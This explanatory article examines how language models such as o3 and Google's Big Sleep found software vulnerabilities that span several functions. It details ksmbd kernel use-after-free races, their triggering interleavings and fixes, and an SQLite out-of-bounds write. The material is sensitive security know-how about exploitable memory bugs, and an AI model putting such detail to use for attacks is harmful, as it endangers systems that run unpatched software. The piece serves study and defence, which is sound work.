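# Cross-function reasoning in publicized software vulnerabilities found by language models

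## What it means to find a bug that spans several functions

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its developers never intended. People have long looked for these flaws by reading source code, by running tools that check code against fixed rules, and by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Since late 2024, researchers have also credited large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, with finding vulnerabilities in widely used software. Early examples include flaws in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, and in the database engine SQLite.

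In many bugs that span several functions, the error lies in how two or more pieces of code fit together, and no piece is wrong by itself. Finding such a bug takes cross-function reasoning, which means combining facts from two or more functions to reach a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Readers of a headline about a model "finding" one can't tell how much of this reasoning the model did. The model may have searched a whole codebase or read only a few pages that someone had picked out for it, and it may have succeeded on the first attempt or the hundredth.

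### A bug in nine lines

A function is a named piece of a program that does one job. When one function runs another, the first is the caller and the second is the callee. The two C functions below belong to an imaginary program that keeps user accounts.

```c
void set_name(struct account *a, char *text) {
    free(a->name);                  // release the old name
    a->name = copy_text(text);      // store a copy of the new one
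}

void trim_name(struct account *a) {
    char *start = a->name;
    while (*start == ' ') start++;  // step over leading spaces
    set_name(a, start);
}
```

Here `a->name` is a pointer, the memory address where the text of the name begins. `set_name` releases the old name and stores a copy of the new one. `trim_name` skips any leading spaces and passes the rest, `start`, to `set_name`. Each function looks correct on its own, but `start` points into the old name, so `set_name` releases that text before copying it. A careful reviewer might dislike the order of the two lines in `set_name`, but the order does no harm until a caller passes in part of the old name.

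A running program keeps data mainly on the stack and the heap. The stack holds each function's working variables until the function returns. The heap holds data that has to last longer, such as the account's name. A C program requests heap memory and must release it explicitly with `free`. Once the program has freed the name's memory, another part of the program may reuse it while `start` still points there.

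A use-after-free occurs when a program uses memory through a pointer after releasing that memory. The leftover pointer is called a dangling pointer. According to MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a read can leak whatever now occupies the memory, and a write can corrupt it. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the space it reserved. If each account had room for 32 characters and `set_name` copied in whatever text it received, a longer name would overwrite neighbouring data. This could happen only if some caller failed to check the length first, so finding a buffer overflow can also require examining more than one function.

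Copying first and releasing second fixes the nine lines in a program that does one thing at a time, but most servers run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side and share memory. Suppose one thread is partway through `trim_name` and has just computed `start` when a second thread calls `set_name` on the same account and releases the old name. The first thread then copies from memory that has been released. This is a race condition, an error that appears only when two threads interleave in a particular order. Usually one thread finishes before the other begins, so the error goes unnoticed.

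The usual protection is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time while the others wait. The lock has to cover the reading and the copying together. Taking it inside `set_name` would not help, because `trim_name` reads the pointer before it calls `set_name`. Every other function that changes the name has to take the same lock.

Programs also use reference counts, which tally an object's current users so that the program releases the object only when nobody needs it. Minyard and Hellstrom set out the Linux kernel's rules in *Adding reference counters (krefs) to kernel objects*. The count starts at one. Code must raise it before passing a pointer to another thread and lower it when finished, and lowering it to zero releases the object. Code that picks up a pointer from a shared place, without already holding a valid one, also needs a lock, because another thread could otherwise release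 the object before the code raises the count. A count covers only the object it belongs to. A correct count on the account would not protect the name, which is a separate piece of memory, but a reader who saw the count could easily conclude that everything reached through the account was safe.

MITRE treats a use-after-free as the result of an earlier mistake, such as a race condition, a badly handled error, releasing memory too soon, or confusion over which part of the program should release it. Most of these mistakes are hard to see by reading one function alone.

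### How often one function is too little

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, sampled 300 functions labelled vulnerable from three popular research datasets. Two security researchers reviewed them by hand and judged that 151 contained a vulnerability. They could not confirm any of the 151 from the function's own code alone. In 43–52% of cases, depending on the dataset, the missing information was the behaviour of another function, and in 40–47% it was the values that callers pass in. The remaining cases depended on shared variables, type definitions or the system the program runs on.

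*On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure. It classes 24.3% of 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs as inter-procedural, with a chain of 2.8 functions on average. The figure is lower mostly because the paper counts a bug as inter-procedural only if the statement that needs repair and the statement that goes wrong are in different functions. Nobody can see the bug in the nine lines above without reading `trim_name`, but it would not count under this definition because a programmer can repair it inside `set_name`, which also makes the bad copy.

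The measure that Risse and colleagues used better reflects what a model had to understand. Their 100% is probably a little high, though, because when a check in either the caller or the callee would have fixed the problem, they counted only the callee as vulnerable, and such a callee depends on its callers almost by definition.

### What to ask of each discovery

Five questions make the published cases comparable.

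1. How much code did the model have in view? This is its context: the code and explanation in front of it when it answers, measured in lines or in tokens, the short chunks of text that models process.
2. What is the least code that contains the bug?
3. Which functions does a reader have to combine?
4. Which facts about object lifetimes or concurrent threads does the explanation need?
5. How many runs found it? A run is one independent attempt from a fresh start, and the hit rate is the share of runs that report the bug. A run that fails to report a bug in the code it received is a miss. A reported bug that is not real is a false positive.

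The answer to the second question is the nine lines as printed, plus the knowledge that `copy_text` reads its input. The explanation has two needed facts, which are statements about named places in the code that any correct explanation must contain: in `trim_name`, `start` points into the old name, and in `set_name`, the release comes before the copy. Explaining the race that remains after the repair requires a further fact, that two threads can reach the same account at once. That fact lies outside the nine lines, so a model given only those lines could identify the race as a possibility but could not confirm it.

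How the context is gathered can determine whether a model sees every function involved in a bug. One common method starts from a chosen function and adds the functions it calls, then the functions those call, down to a set call depth. A search that starts from `trim_name` reaches `set_name` at a depth of one, but a search that starts from `set_name` won't reach `trim_name` at any depth, because the method adds only called functions, not their callers.

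Only the finder knows how much code the model saw and how many runs there were. Anyone can read the source to work out the least code needed to find the bug, the functions it spans and the facts needed to recognize it, although careful readers may disagree over whether a small helper such as `copy_text` counts. Some finders also report these figures; Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* does so for ksmbd. Below, "reported" marks a count from the finder, and "counted from the code" marks one from reading the source.

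### Finding, recognizing and explaining

Anyone searching a large codebase for a bug starts without knowing where to look. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The median codebase had 613,227 lines in 1,811 files, and the median repair changed seven lines in one file.

Recognizing a bug in code that somebody has already isolated is a smaller task than finding it in a whole codebase. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, treats scanning a codebase for functions worth examining and spotting the flaw in the right code as separate jobs. His tests gave models the vulnerable function, often with a hint, and he calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells a system for doing both jobs. Models can also score well on isolated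 functions without understanding the code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it scored about as well as the leading detectors.

Explaining a bug after a crash is different again, because the crash report often already lists the functions to combine. Developers often build programs with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory and print the chain of calls that led there. For the nine lines, that chain would be `copy_text`, called from `set_name`, called from `trim_name`. The remaining task is to explain why these functions misuse memory when combined.

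The benchmark *CyberGym* (2025) arranges these differences into four levels. Its agents, which are models that work in steps and can use tools, must produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability. At level 0 an agent gets only the vulnerable code. Level 1 adds a written description of the bug, level 2 adds the call chain from a crash, and level 3 adds the repair. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) notes that levels 2 and 3 reveal parts of the solution. Level 1 descriptions can also reveal the bug's approximate location and root cause, so only level 0 comes close to testing whether an agent can find a bug. The difference shows up in results. Shi and colleagues found that agents often succeeded at writing repairs but had difficulty detecting the vulnerability and producing an input to trigger it.

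A crash also doesn't establish which bug a model has found. One defect can crash a program in several ways, and two defects can fail in the same function, as Ding and Wu (2026) note in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. In the nine lines, for example, the wrong order of release and copy and the later race both fail in `copy_text`, through the same two functions. Ding and Wu reviewed 1,286 inputs from one model, all of which had passed CyberGym's automatic check. They judged that 89 triggered a defect other than the intended one and that 10 more lacked enough evidence, which lowered the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. They relied on a language model for many of these verdicts and say they need independent validation. Still, a fair count of hits has to compare the causes of crashes, because matching the crashes themselves is not enough.

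### What each kind of evidence can show

A finder's report is usually the only source for the prompt, the code in the model's input and the number of attempts. Because it describes a success on code that the finder chose, it can show that a model is able to find a certain bug in a certain context, but it provides little evidence of how the same model would perform on code that nobody had singled out.

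An agent's transcript also shows the order of events, so a reader can check whether the agent stated the facts needed to explain the bug before or after a crash. In the SQLite transcript from Google Project Zero, the agent's explanation becomes precise only after the program has crashed. However, published transcripts tend to be excerpts and may leave out the steps that matter.

Disclosure records, the public entries for known vulnerabilities, are terse. One of MITRE's examples reads, in full, "incorrectly tracking a reference count leads to use-after-free". A record like this confirms the type of bug but doesn't include the functions involved, the context or the number of attempts. The code change that fixed the bug is usually far more informative, because a reader can work out the needed facts from it.

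Repeated runs measure how reliably a model finds a bug. If every run has the same chance *p* of reporting the bug, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hit rate of 5%, a single run misses the bug 19 times out of 20, but a batch of 20 runs finds it about 64% of the time and a batch of 100 almost always does. An announced discovery may therefore come from a model that misses the bug on nearly every run. Even 100 failed runs do not prove that a model cannot find the bug, since a model with a hit rate of 3% would miss it in all 100 about one time in twenty.

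Measured repeatability varies widely. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of the image library Pillow produced 125 to 147 findings each. Of the 243 distinct findings, only 56 appeared in every scan. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports higher repeatability for known flaws. Of the 158 that models found at least once, 134 turned up in all five runs, and the results that varied between runs were mostly reports that matched no known flaw. But that benchmark uses small JavaScript programs and takes one existing tool's findings as its reference, and its flaws may be easy to find.

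A rediscovery test gives a model the old, vulnerable code without the bug's description or fix and checks whether it reports the same bug. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) used 95 public vulnerabilities found in real projects by the AI system of AISLE, their employer. A report counts only if it matches the original in code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. Of the combinations of model, bug and setting that succeeded at least once in four identical passes, 62% also failed at least once, so the results were much less consistent than Snyk's.

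The test has acknowledged limits. It supplies the files to examine, a median of 911 lines, so the task is something between finding a bug and recognizing one. Every task contains a bug, and nobody checked the unmatched reports, so the test gives no false-positive rate. The vulnerabilities are also public, so a model may have seen them in training and be remembering the answer. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reduced that last risk by scanning a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. There, an average run found only 68–91%, depending on the model, of the security flaws that the same model found over two runs.

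## The ksmbd use-after-free bugs and the facts they require

ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file server, implements SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share folders over a network. According to the Linux kernel's *KSMBD* documentation, the work has two parts: code in the kernel handles file operations where speed matters, and an ordinary program called ksmbd.mountd manages user accounts. Mistakes in the kernel part are especially dangerous because kernel code controls the whole machine. ksmbd does not run by default, though, as the security firm Doyensec notes in *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025), so the bugs below matter only on machines whose administrators have switched it on.

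In spring 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan reported two use-after-free bugs in ksmbd, listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-37778 and CVE-2025-37899. He found the first by reading the code, and OpenAI's model o3 found the second while he was testing the model on the first. In both bugs, ksmbd releases the same small object too early. One thread is enough to trigger the first bug, but the second requires two.

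### Connections, sessions and users

ksmbd starts a separate thread for each client connection. This thread reads incoming requests and puts them in a queue. A pool of worker threads takes requests from the queue and carries them out. A worker looks up the request's command number in a table and calls that command's handler function. The handler for writing to a file is `smb2_write`, the one for logging in is `smb2_sess_setup`, and the one for logging off is `smb2_session_logoff`. Because there are many workers, several requests from one client can be in progress at once.

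A session object represents one login and lasts across many requests. Its `sess->user` field points to a user object that holds the account's name, its password key and some flags. The function `ksmbd_free_user` frees the user object and everything in it.

A session usually has one connection, but version 3 of SMB has a feature called multichannel that allows several, so that a client with two network links can use both. Microsoft's *2.2.5 SMB2 SESSION_SETUP Request*, a page of the protocol's specification, defines a flag that a client sets to bind an existing session to a new connection. ksmbd accepts the flag only if the connection uses SMB 3.0 or later and the administrator has switched multichannel on. This condition appears in code changed by *ksmbd*, a patch by Namjae Jeon, who maintains ksmbd. Once the new connection is bound, a request on either connection reaches the same session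 object, and through it the same user object.

Binding has been hard to get right. A bound session is not in the new connection's own session list, so ksmbd marks the connection, which makes the lookup function search every session on the server. A marked connection could therefore look up any session by its number, including sessions it had never joined, so a patch from April 2026, the Linux kernel's *ksmbd* (2026), narrowed the search. Another fix, which Kim describes in *ksmbd*, stopped a failed binding request from expiring a session that the requester had no right to expire.

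The session object already had some protection when Heelan began reading. After an outside report of a race between logoff and session setup, Jeon had given sessions a reference count. Doyensec found that this repair introduced a bug in which the worker lowered the count at the end of a request and then called `smb3_preauth_hash_rsp`, which still read the session. Doyensec also found two threads removing the same expired session from a shared table without taking the table's lock. The fuzzer syzkaller hit both errors but could not produce an input that reproduced either one, so people had to work out the causes from the crash reports.

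Races over sessions were already familiar in ksmbd, and the maintainers had added a reference count to deal with them. The count covers the session but not the user object inside it. The nine-line example has the same problem with the account and its name.

### The Kerberos bug: one thread and three inferences

Kerberos is a login system in which a client proves who it is with a ticket from a central server. ksmbd handles such logins in `krb5_authenticate`, which calls another function with a confusingly similar name, `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate`. In shortened form, the faulty part of the first function is:

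```c
if (sess->state == SMB2_SESSION_VALID)
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);        // release the old user object

retval = ksmbd_krb5_authenticate(...);  // expected to store a new one
if (retval)
    return -EINVAL;                     // login failed, so stop here
```

The code would be safe if the inner function always stored a new user object, or if no code accessed `sess->user` after a failure. Heelan saw that neither was true. He lists three things a reader has to work out.

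The release runs only if the session is already valid. A new session becomes valid only after a login succeeds, so a first login never reaches the release. But a client that has already logged in can send a second session setup request on the same session. SMB needs to allow this because sessions expire. Microsoft's *3.3.1.8 Per Session* includes a time after which the client must authenticate again. A reader who thinks of `smb2_sess_setup` only as the code for a first login will conclude that the release never happens.

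`ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` asks the program outside the kernel to check the ticket, and stores a new user object only near the end. It can return before then if no answer arrives, if the program rejects the ticket, or if there is no memory for the new object. On each of these paths, `sess->user` still contains the address of the freed object.

**Later use of the pointer.** The failure propagates up to `smb2_sess_setup`, whose error-handling code reads a flag in the user object to decide whether to make the client wait before trying again. The code first checks that `sess->user` is not NULL, the value that marks a pointer as pointing to nothing. A dangling pointer still contains an address, so it passes this check.

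The explanation combines three functions, by a count from the code, plus the small helper that releases the object. `smb2_sess_setup` calls `krb5_authenticate`, which calls `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate`, and errors return along the same route. All the facts lie on this single chain of calls, and none concerns a second thread.

Heelan puts the least code to read at about 3,300 lines, counting every ksmbd function called between the arrival of a packet and the use of the freed memory. That is a reasonable measure of the search facing someone who doesn't know which functions matter, but the reasoning itself requires far less code. One of the successful reports he published, *claude_3_7_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt*, by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, quotes the relevant parts of all four functions in just under 100 lines (counted from the report) and reaches the right conclusion from them. The other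 3,200 or so lines are code that a reader has to rule out.

Heelan describes the bug as "not trivial" but also "not insanely complicated", and says he could walk a colleague through the whole path in ten minutes. He chose it as a test partly for that reason. A reader can follow the path with little knowledge of the rest of the kernel, or of the parts of ksmbd unrelated to connections and logins.

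o3's published report on the same bug, *o3_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt*, is shorter and less exact. It gives the right release and the right later use, and explains that the session must already be valid. But it describes the new user object as being allocated inside `krb5_authenticate`, when the allocation is actually in `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate`, a function the report never mentions. The conclusion survives because the early returns have the same effect wherever they happen. On a strict count of needed facts, the misplaced allocation would cost this report a point that Claude's would keep.

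### The logoff bug: five facts and two threads

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the command handlers, about 12,000 lines with the surrounding code, to see whether it could still find the Kerberos bug. Among the results he noticed a report of a bug he had not known about. It concerned the function that logs a session off:

```c
ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);        // wait for requests in progress
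/* ... mark the session as expired ... */
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);   // release the user object
    sess->user = NULL;             // clear the pointer
}
```

The code looks careful because it waits for other requests to finish before releasing anything and clears the pointer afterwards. The wait would be enough if every session had only one connection, since every other request that could use the session would have finished by then. To see the mistake, a reader has to know that a session can have several connections and that the wait covers requests on only one of them.

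| Needed fact | Where it is in the code | If it were otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Two connections can share one session | The binding branch of `smb2_sess_setup` | Waiting on one connection would be enough |
| A request holds a reference to the session but none to the user object | `smb2_check_user_session` | The user object would stay until the request ended |
| Logoff waits only for requests on its own connection | `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` | No request would still be running |
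| Logoff then releases the user object | `smb2_session_logoff` | There would be no dangling pointer |
| Handlers on the other connection use `sess->user` while they run | `smb2_sess_setup` and others | Nothing would touch the released memory |

All five facts are in o3's report, and changing any one of them would remove the bug. The facts in the table involve four functions (counted from the code), or five with `ksmbd_free_user`. The next table shows, from top to bottom, one order of events that triggers the bug.

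| Worker A, on the second connection | Worker B, on the first connection |
|---|---|
| Starts a request. `smb2_check_user_session` finds the shared session and secures a reference to it. | |
| Continues with the request, which will need `sess->user`. | Starts a logoff for the same session. |
| | `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` returns, because no other request is running on the first connection. |
| | `ksmbd_free_user` releases the user object. |
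| Uses the user object, which no longer exists. | |
| | Sets `sess->user` to NULL. |

The source code supports the less obvious of these steps. In OpenBMC's copy of the kernel, `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle` in *connection.c* is a single statement that waits until the connection it was given has fewer than two requests running. The logoff itself counts as one of those requests. The function doesn't check any other connection.

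An earlier version of the logoff code looped through the other connections bound to the session and waited for them. Jeon removed the loop, reasoning that logoff didn't need to wait because the session would be destroyed only when those connections were released. This reasoning is sound for the session object but not for the user object, which logoff released immediately, whatever the other connections were doing. The bug therefore depends on the two objects having different lifetimes, which Jeon, the person who knew the code best, had apparently treated as the same.

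A later change by Jeon added a second waiting function, `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle_sess_id`, which takes a session number and lets the server wait for operations to finish before it destroys a client's previous session. The two functions are next to each other in the file and have nearly the same name, so a quick reader could easily assume that logoff calls the broader one.

The lock in `smb2_session_logoff` does not prevent the use-after-free either. The function holds the lock while it marks the session as expired, but unlocks it before freeing the user object. Freeing the object under the lock would not have been enough, because each connection has its own lock and a worker on the second connection would have a different one.

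o3's statement about the reference count is right, though the exact place depends on the version of the kernel. At one time `smb2_check_user_session` raised the count itself. Jeon later removed that line and relied on `ksmbd_session_lookup_all`, the lookup function it calls, to supply the reference. A reader of the newer code has to go one call deeper to confirm that the session is protected. Neither version protects the user object.

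o3's report is weakest on the last fact in the table. It mentions `smb2_open` and `smb2_write` and gives three sample expressions that use `sess->user`, but it doesn't tie each expression to a particular line in a particular handler. In the kernel patch, Heelan's description of the bug gives just one example, a worker in `smb2_sess_setup` handling a request to bind to the session that is being logged off. This use is easy to confirm because that function's error-handling code reads the user's flags. One confirmed use is enough to establish the bug, so o3's imprecision doesn't affect the conclusion.

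This bug also differs from the Kerberos bug in that its facts cannot all be reached by following calls down from one handler. Following calls down from `smb2_session_logoff` leads to the wait and the release but never to `smb2_write` or `smb2_sess_setup`, because the handlers are connected only through the session they share. For the Kerberos test, Heelan had collected code by following calls down from session setup, a method that would not have included the logoff handler. He came across the new bug only after he had gathered the code for all the handlers together.

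### Why clearing the pointer does not help

Programmers often set a pointer to NULL after releasing the memory it points to, so that later code can check whether the memory is still allocated. This works in a single thread if the later code does check, but it fails when a second thread can use the pointer at the same time.

After `ksmbd_free_user` has run and before the next line takes effect, `sess->user` still contains the old address, and another worker can read it. That interval is tiny, but a worker can also fetch the address before the release and use it afterward. Clearing `sess->user` doesn't change a copy that another thread has already made, just as replacing `a->name` didn't change `start` in the nine-line example.

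For the same reason, reversing the two lines so that the pointer is cleared first would not be enough, and neither would testing for NULL before every use. The error-handling code in `smb2_sess_setup` makes that test, but another thread can free the object after a worker passes the test and before it reads the flags. If a worker reads the pointer after it has been cleared and doesn't test it, the kernel tries to dereference a NULL pointer, which o3's report classes as a denial of service.

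Heelan had made this mistake in his first repair of the Kerberos bug. His post describes the repair as the fix he proposed, but it also went into the Linux kernel, where a change log dates it to 15 April 2025. The patch set `sess->user` to NULL after the release. This is correct for the single-threaded case, the only one his description covers, in which the inner function returns without storing a new user and `smb2_sess_setup` then uses the old one.

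When he read o3's report on logoff, he saw code that already cleared the pointer and was still vulnerable. His own patch had the same weakness, because nothing prevented a second connection from using the session during a repeated Kerberos login. He had used session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd bug but hadn't thought of it here.

He then reread o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some contained the same error he had made, while others noted that binding made the NULL assignment insufficient. He doesn't give counts, so the model's success rate on this point is unknown. The o3 report he published contains the error. It recommends setting the pointer to NULL or, preferably, keeping the old user object until the new one exists. The second suggestion would fix the failed-login case but would still release an object that another connection might be using. Claude's report makes nearly the same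 two suggestions. The o3 report ends by stating that o3 found no other use-after-free in the session setup code, although the race was in the same few lines.

Both published reports correctly identify CVE-2025-37778, but following their advice would leave the code vulnerable, which matters for how one counts a success. A model can find this bug with only the facts about one thread, but those facts are not enough to fix it. Heelan says that if he had used o3 from the start he would "in theory" have produced a better fix, but that there were probably too many false reports for him to have read each one closely enough to notice.

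### What the kernel changed

Heelan's (2025) actual fix for the logoff bug in *ksmbd* deleted the four lines that test, release and clear `sess->user`, and added no code. Jeon approved the patch, and Steve French, another kernel developer, committed it on 25 April 2025. The user object now stays in place after logoff, and the server releases it when destroying the session.

This solution is neat because it needs no new lock or reference count. The session already has a count, and every running request holds a reference to the session. If the user object lasts exactly as long as the session, the existing count protects both. The drawback is that some account data stays in memory a little longer.

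Heelan's second fix for the Kerberos bug follows the same idea. It removes the early release from `krb5_authenticate` and changes how `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` handles a successful login. If the session has no user object, the function stores the new one. If the session already has one, the function checks that both objects describe the same user. If they do, it keeps the original and discards the new one; otherwise, the login fails. Heelan explains in the patch that the earlier NULL assignment had left a moment in which another thread could still use the released object.

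The leftover race received its own CVE number, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025). People confused the two repairs for some time. When developers of the Linux distribution openEuler adapted the second patch for an older kernel, they filed it under the original Kerberos bug's number and noted that the first repair "still has issues".

Fixes also reach older kernels slowly. Kalashnikov (2025) submitted the *ksmbd* logoff patch for kernel 6.1 in late November 2025, seven months after it entered the mainline kernel.

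### What Heelan supplied and what o3 inferred

Heelan used o3 without any tools. It could not search, compile or run the code, so it had no crash report to start from, and everything in its explanation had to come from the text he gave it or from its training. Because he also published most of the prompts, the human contribution is fairly easy to list, at least for the smaller test.

In his general instructions, which he published as *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, Heelan told o3 to look for "dangling pointers that lead to use-after-free vulnerabilities". This narrowed the task a great deal, because o3 did not have to consider the many other ways kernel code can go wrong. A reader with that instruction can go to each place where the code releases memory and check what other code might have the address.

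Heelan also instructed the model to write down the path from the entry point to the bug, check how each condition along the way could be met, and look for contradictions. It was to report nothing if it couldn't cite all the code involved. Heelan compares his prompt to "saying a prayer", and had not run enough tests to know whether any of this helped.

A second file, *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, contains his notes on the architecture. He explains that ksmbd has parts inside and outside the kernel, that attackers can connect over the network, and that the outside part is trustworthy but may return errors. He also writes that ksmbd starts new threads for connections and that "concurrent processing is possible".

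Two of these remarks come close to needed facts. The remark about errors points towards one of the paths on which `ksmbd_krb5_authenticate` leaves the old pointer in place. The remark about concurrency indicates that requests can overlap, so o3 didn't have to discover from the code that threads mattered. The notes don't mention binding, reference counts or the user object. They were written for the smaller test and describe the supplied code as covering session setup requests. *CVE-2025-37899 PoC*, a listing of the published files, does not include the 12,000-line input, so outsiders cannot repeat the exact test in which o3 found the logoff bug.

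His largest contribution was choosing the code. For the Kerberos test he followed calls to a depth of three because he knew this would include everything needed to understand the bug. Someone who didn't know the bug would have had to guess the depth. His choice for the larger test relied much less on knowing the answer. He included every command handler in one file, and the code that sets up connections, closes them and passes requests to the handlers. He wasn't looking for a logoff bug and had no reason to favour the functions that explain it. But he had still picked ksmbd out of the whole kernel, and the part of ksmbd where he already knew of a similar mistake.

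o3 had to work out from this material that two connections could share a session, that the reference count covered the session but not the user object, that the wait covered only one connection, and that requests on the other connection could still reach the user object. Each fact is easy to see once someone points to it. Connecting them is hard because the functions involved don't call one another and the logoff code looks safe. The hints in the prompt account for only a small part of this cross-function reasoning.

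A reader named Ryan objected in the comments under Heelan's post that language models "understand nothing" and only predict text. He added that Heelan had made the discovery himself while going through the model's false reports, and that it was unsurprising that the new bug resembled the one he was testing for. Heelan replied that he was not claiming the model had human-like understanding. He said he would use the same words for a fuzzer or another analysis tool that solved the problem, and that he finds it useful to think of the model as a source of samples that somebody has to check.

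Ryan has a point about the resemblance. Both bugs release `sess->user`, the prompt asked for bugs of that type, and the larger input included the faulty Kerberos code. A model that had noticed one release of the object might well look at the others. But the resemblance doesn't explain the other bug, because the Kerberos bug can be explained without mentioning binding or the wait in `ksmbd_conn_wait_idle`. The published o3 report on the Kerberos bug mentions neither.

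The discovery is most fairly credited to both o3 and Heelan. o3 wrote an explanation that was correct in all its main points. Its report was one file among a hundred, and useless reports outnumbered useful ones by roughly fifty to one. Heelan read it, recognized that the bug was real and previously unknown, and then worked out the repair.

### How serious the bugs are

Heelan's title calls the logoff bug a "remote zeroday", meaning a flaw that an attacker could reach over a network and the developers did not yet know about. The bug's public severity ratings vary. They use CVSS, a 0-to-10 scale that combines the damage an attacker could do with assumptions about the access the attacker needs.

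Rapid7 (2025) lists a score of 9.8 for the Kerberos bug, based on an attacker anywhere on the network with no account and no help from a user. The vulnerability tracker Intruder shows a score of 7.8 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, based on an attacker who already has local access to the machine and a low-privilege account. Both scores are for the same few lines of code, and most of the difference comes from whether the attacker is assumed to be on the network or on the machine itself.

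An attacker with network access and an ordinary account would be closer to what the code requires than either set of assumptions. The bug is in a server that takes requests over the network, so the attacker doesn't need local access. But the early release happens only if the session is already valid, which ordinarily means the client has logged in, so assuming an attacker with no account seems too generous.

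Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, rates the leftover Kerberos race as low in *CVE-2025-37924 kernel* (2025). On its page for the logoff bug, *CVE-2025-37899*, Red Hat warns that its ratings can differ from those of other organisations because they depend on how each vendor builds and ships the software. The logoff bug requires fairly strict conditions: the server must be running ksmbd with multichannel switched on, two connections must share a session, and a request must overlap with the logoff at the wrong moment. The bug is not harmless, but describing it only as "remote" exaggerates how many machines were at risk.

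o3's report predicts that the bug could let an attacker run code inside the kernel. Heelan's post doesn't demonstrate this. What the accepted patch confirms is the cause: another thread could be using the user object when logoff released it.

### Whether it was the first of its kind

Heelan wrote that, as far as he was aware, this was the first public discussion of a language model finding "a vulnerability of that nature". He meant a bug whose explanation requires reasoning about concurrent connections and an object they share without a reference count. His claim is narrower than many retellings of it, because he didn't say this was the first vulnerability a language model had found, either overall or in the Linux kernel.

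The best-known earlier case, Google's SQLite discovery announced in late 2024, does not contradict him because it concerned a number with a special meaning and involved no second thread. The earlier ksmbd races described above were closely related to the logoff bug, but the ones Doyensec found came from fuzzing and manual analysis. This type of bug was therefore already known, though the method of finding it could still have been new.

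Public records can't settle the question. The description of Heelan's patch explains the race and includes his name, but it doesn't mention o3 or any other model. The bug's entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database connects it to a language model only through links to his blog post and a discussion of that post. Without the post, the discovery would look like ordinary work by a human researcher. Other researchers may have used models earlier without saying so. His claim is plausible as a statement about public discussion, but it remains unproven.

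## What Big Sleep's transcript shows about the SQLite bug

o3 had only text to work from when it explained the ksmbd logoff bug. About half a year earlier, a Google agent called Big Sleep had found a bug in the database engine SQLite, and this agent could run the software it was studying. Google also published part of what the agent wrote along the way, which makes it possible to compare its explanation before the program crashed with its explanation afterwards.

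Big Sleep is a joint project of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero. The Big Sleep team reported the bug to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Project Zero said that, as far as the team knew, this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The word "exploitable" matters because Team Atlanta's AI system had already found a less serious SQLite crash that year, in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. That crash gave Google the idea of trying SQLite.

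### How the agent worked

The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its scaffold included a code browser, which let it look up any part of the source, and a debugger, which let it run SQLite on a test input and pause at a chosen function.

The researchers collected recent commits (recorded changes to the code) and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developer's message and the changed lines, then asked it to search the current code for related problems that the change might not have fixed. Security researchers call this variant analysis. Attackers do it by hand because similar bugs often remain near a repaired one. The team thought this method suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search because it started from a concrete theory.

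Unlike Heelan, who chose the code that o3 would read, Google chose only a starting point, and the agent decided what to open next. The agent had access to the whole SQLite repository, but Google did not publish how much of it the agent read.

### A column number of −1

The bug is in the code for `generate_series`, a virtual table, meaning that SQLite computes its rows on request instead of storing them. It produces a sequence of numbers and has the columns `value`, `start`, `stop` and `step`. When a query filters a virtual table, SQLite's query planner, which chooses an efficient way to run the query, turns each condition into a constraint. It passes the list of constraints to one of the table's functions, which works out how to use them. For `generate_series`, this function is `seriesBestIndex`.

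Each constraint has a field called `iColumn`, which holds the number of the column it applies to. Columns are numbered from 0. A condition can also apply to the row ID, a number that identifies the row and has no column of its own, and for that case the planner stores −1. This −1 is a sentinel value, an ordinary-looking number reserved to carry a special meaning. In shortened form, `seriesBestIndex` does this with it:

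```c
int aIdx[7];                      // seven places, numbered 0 to 6

iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - SERIES_COLUMN_START;   // subtract 1
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );     // checked only in debug builds
aIdx[iCol] = i;                   // write to place iCol
```

The subtraction makes `start`, the column numbered 1, correspond to the first place in the array.

| Constraint on | `iColumn` | `iCol` | Result |
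|---|---|---|---|
| `start` | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 | Correct |
| `step` | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| Row ID | −1 | −2 | Write lands before the array |

A constraint on `value`, column 0, would also produce an invalid index, −1, if it reached the subtraction. The function must handle these constraints earlier, since according to a comment beside the array, two other places are reserved for them. Otherwise everyday queries would have failed and the developers would have noticed at once.

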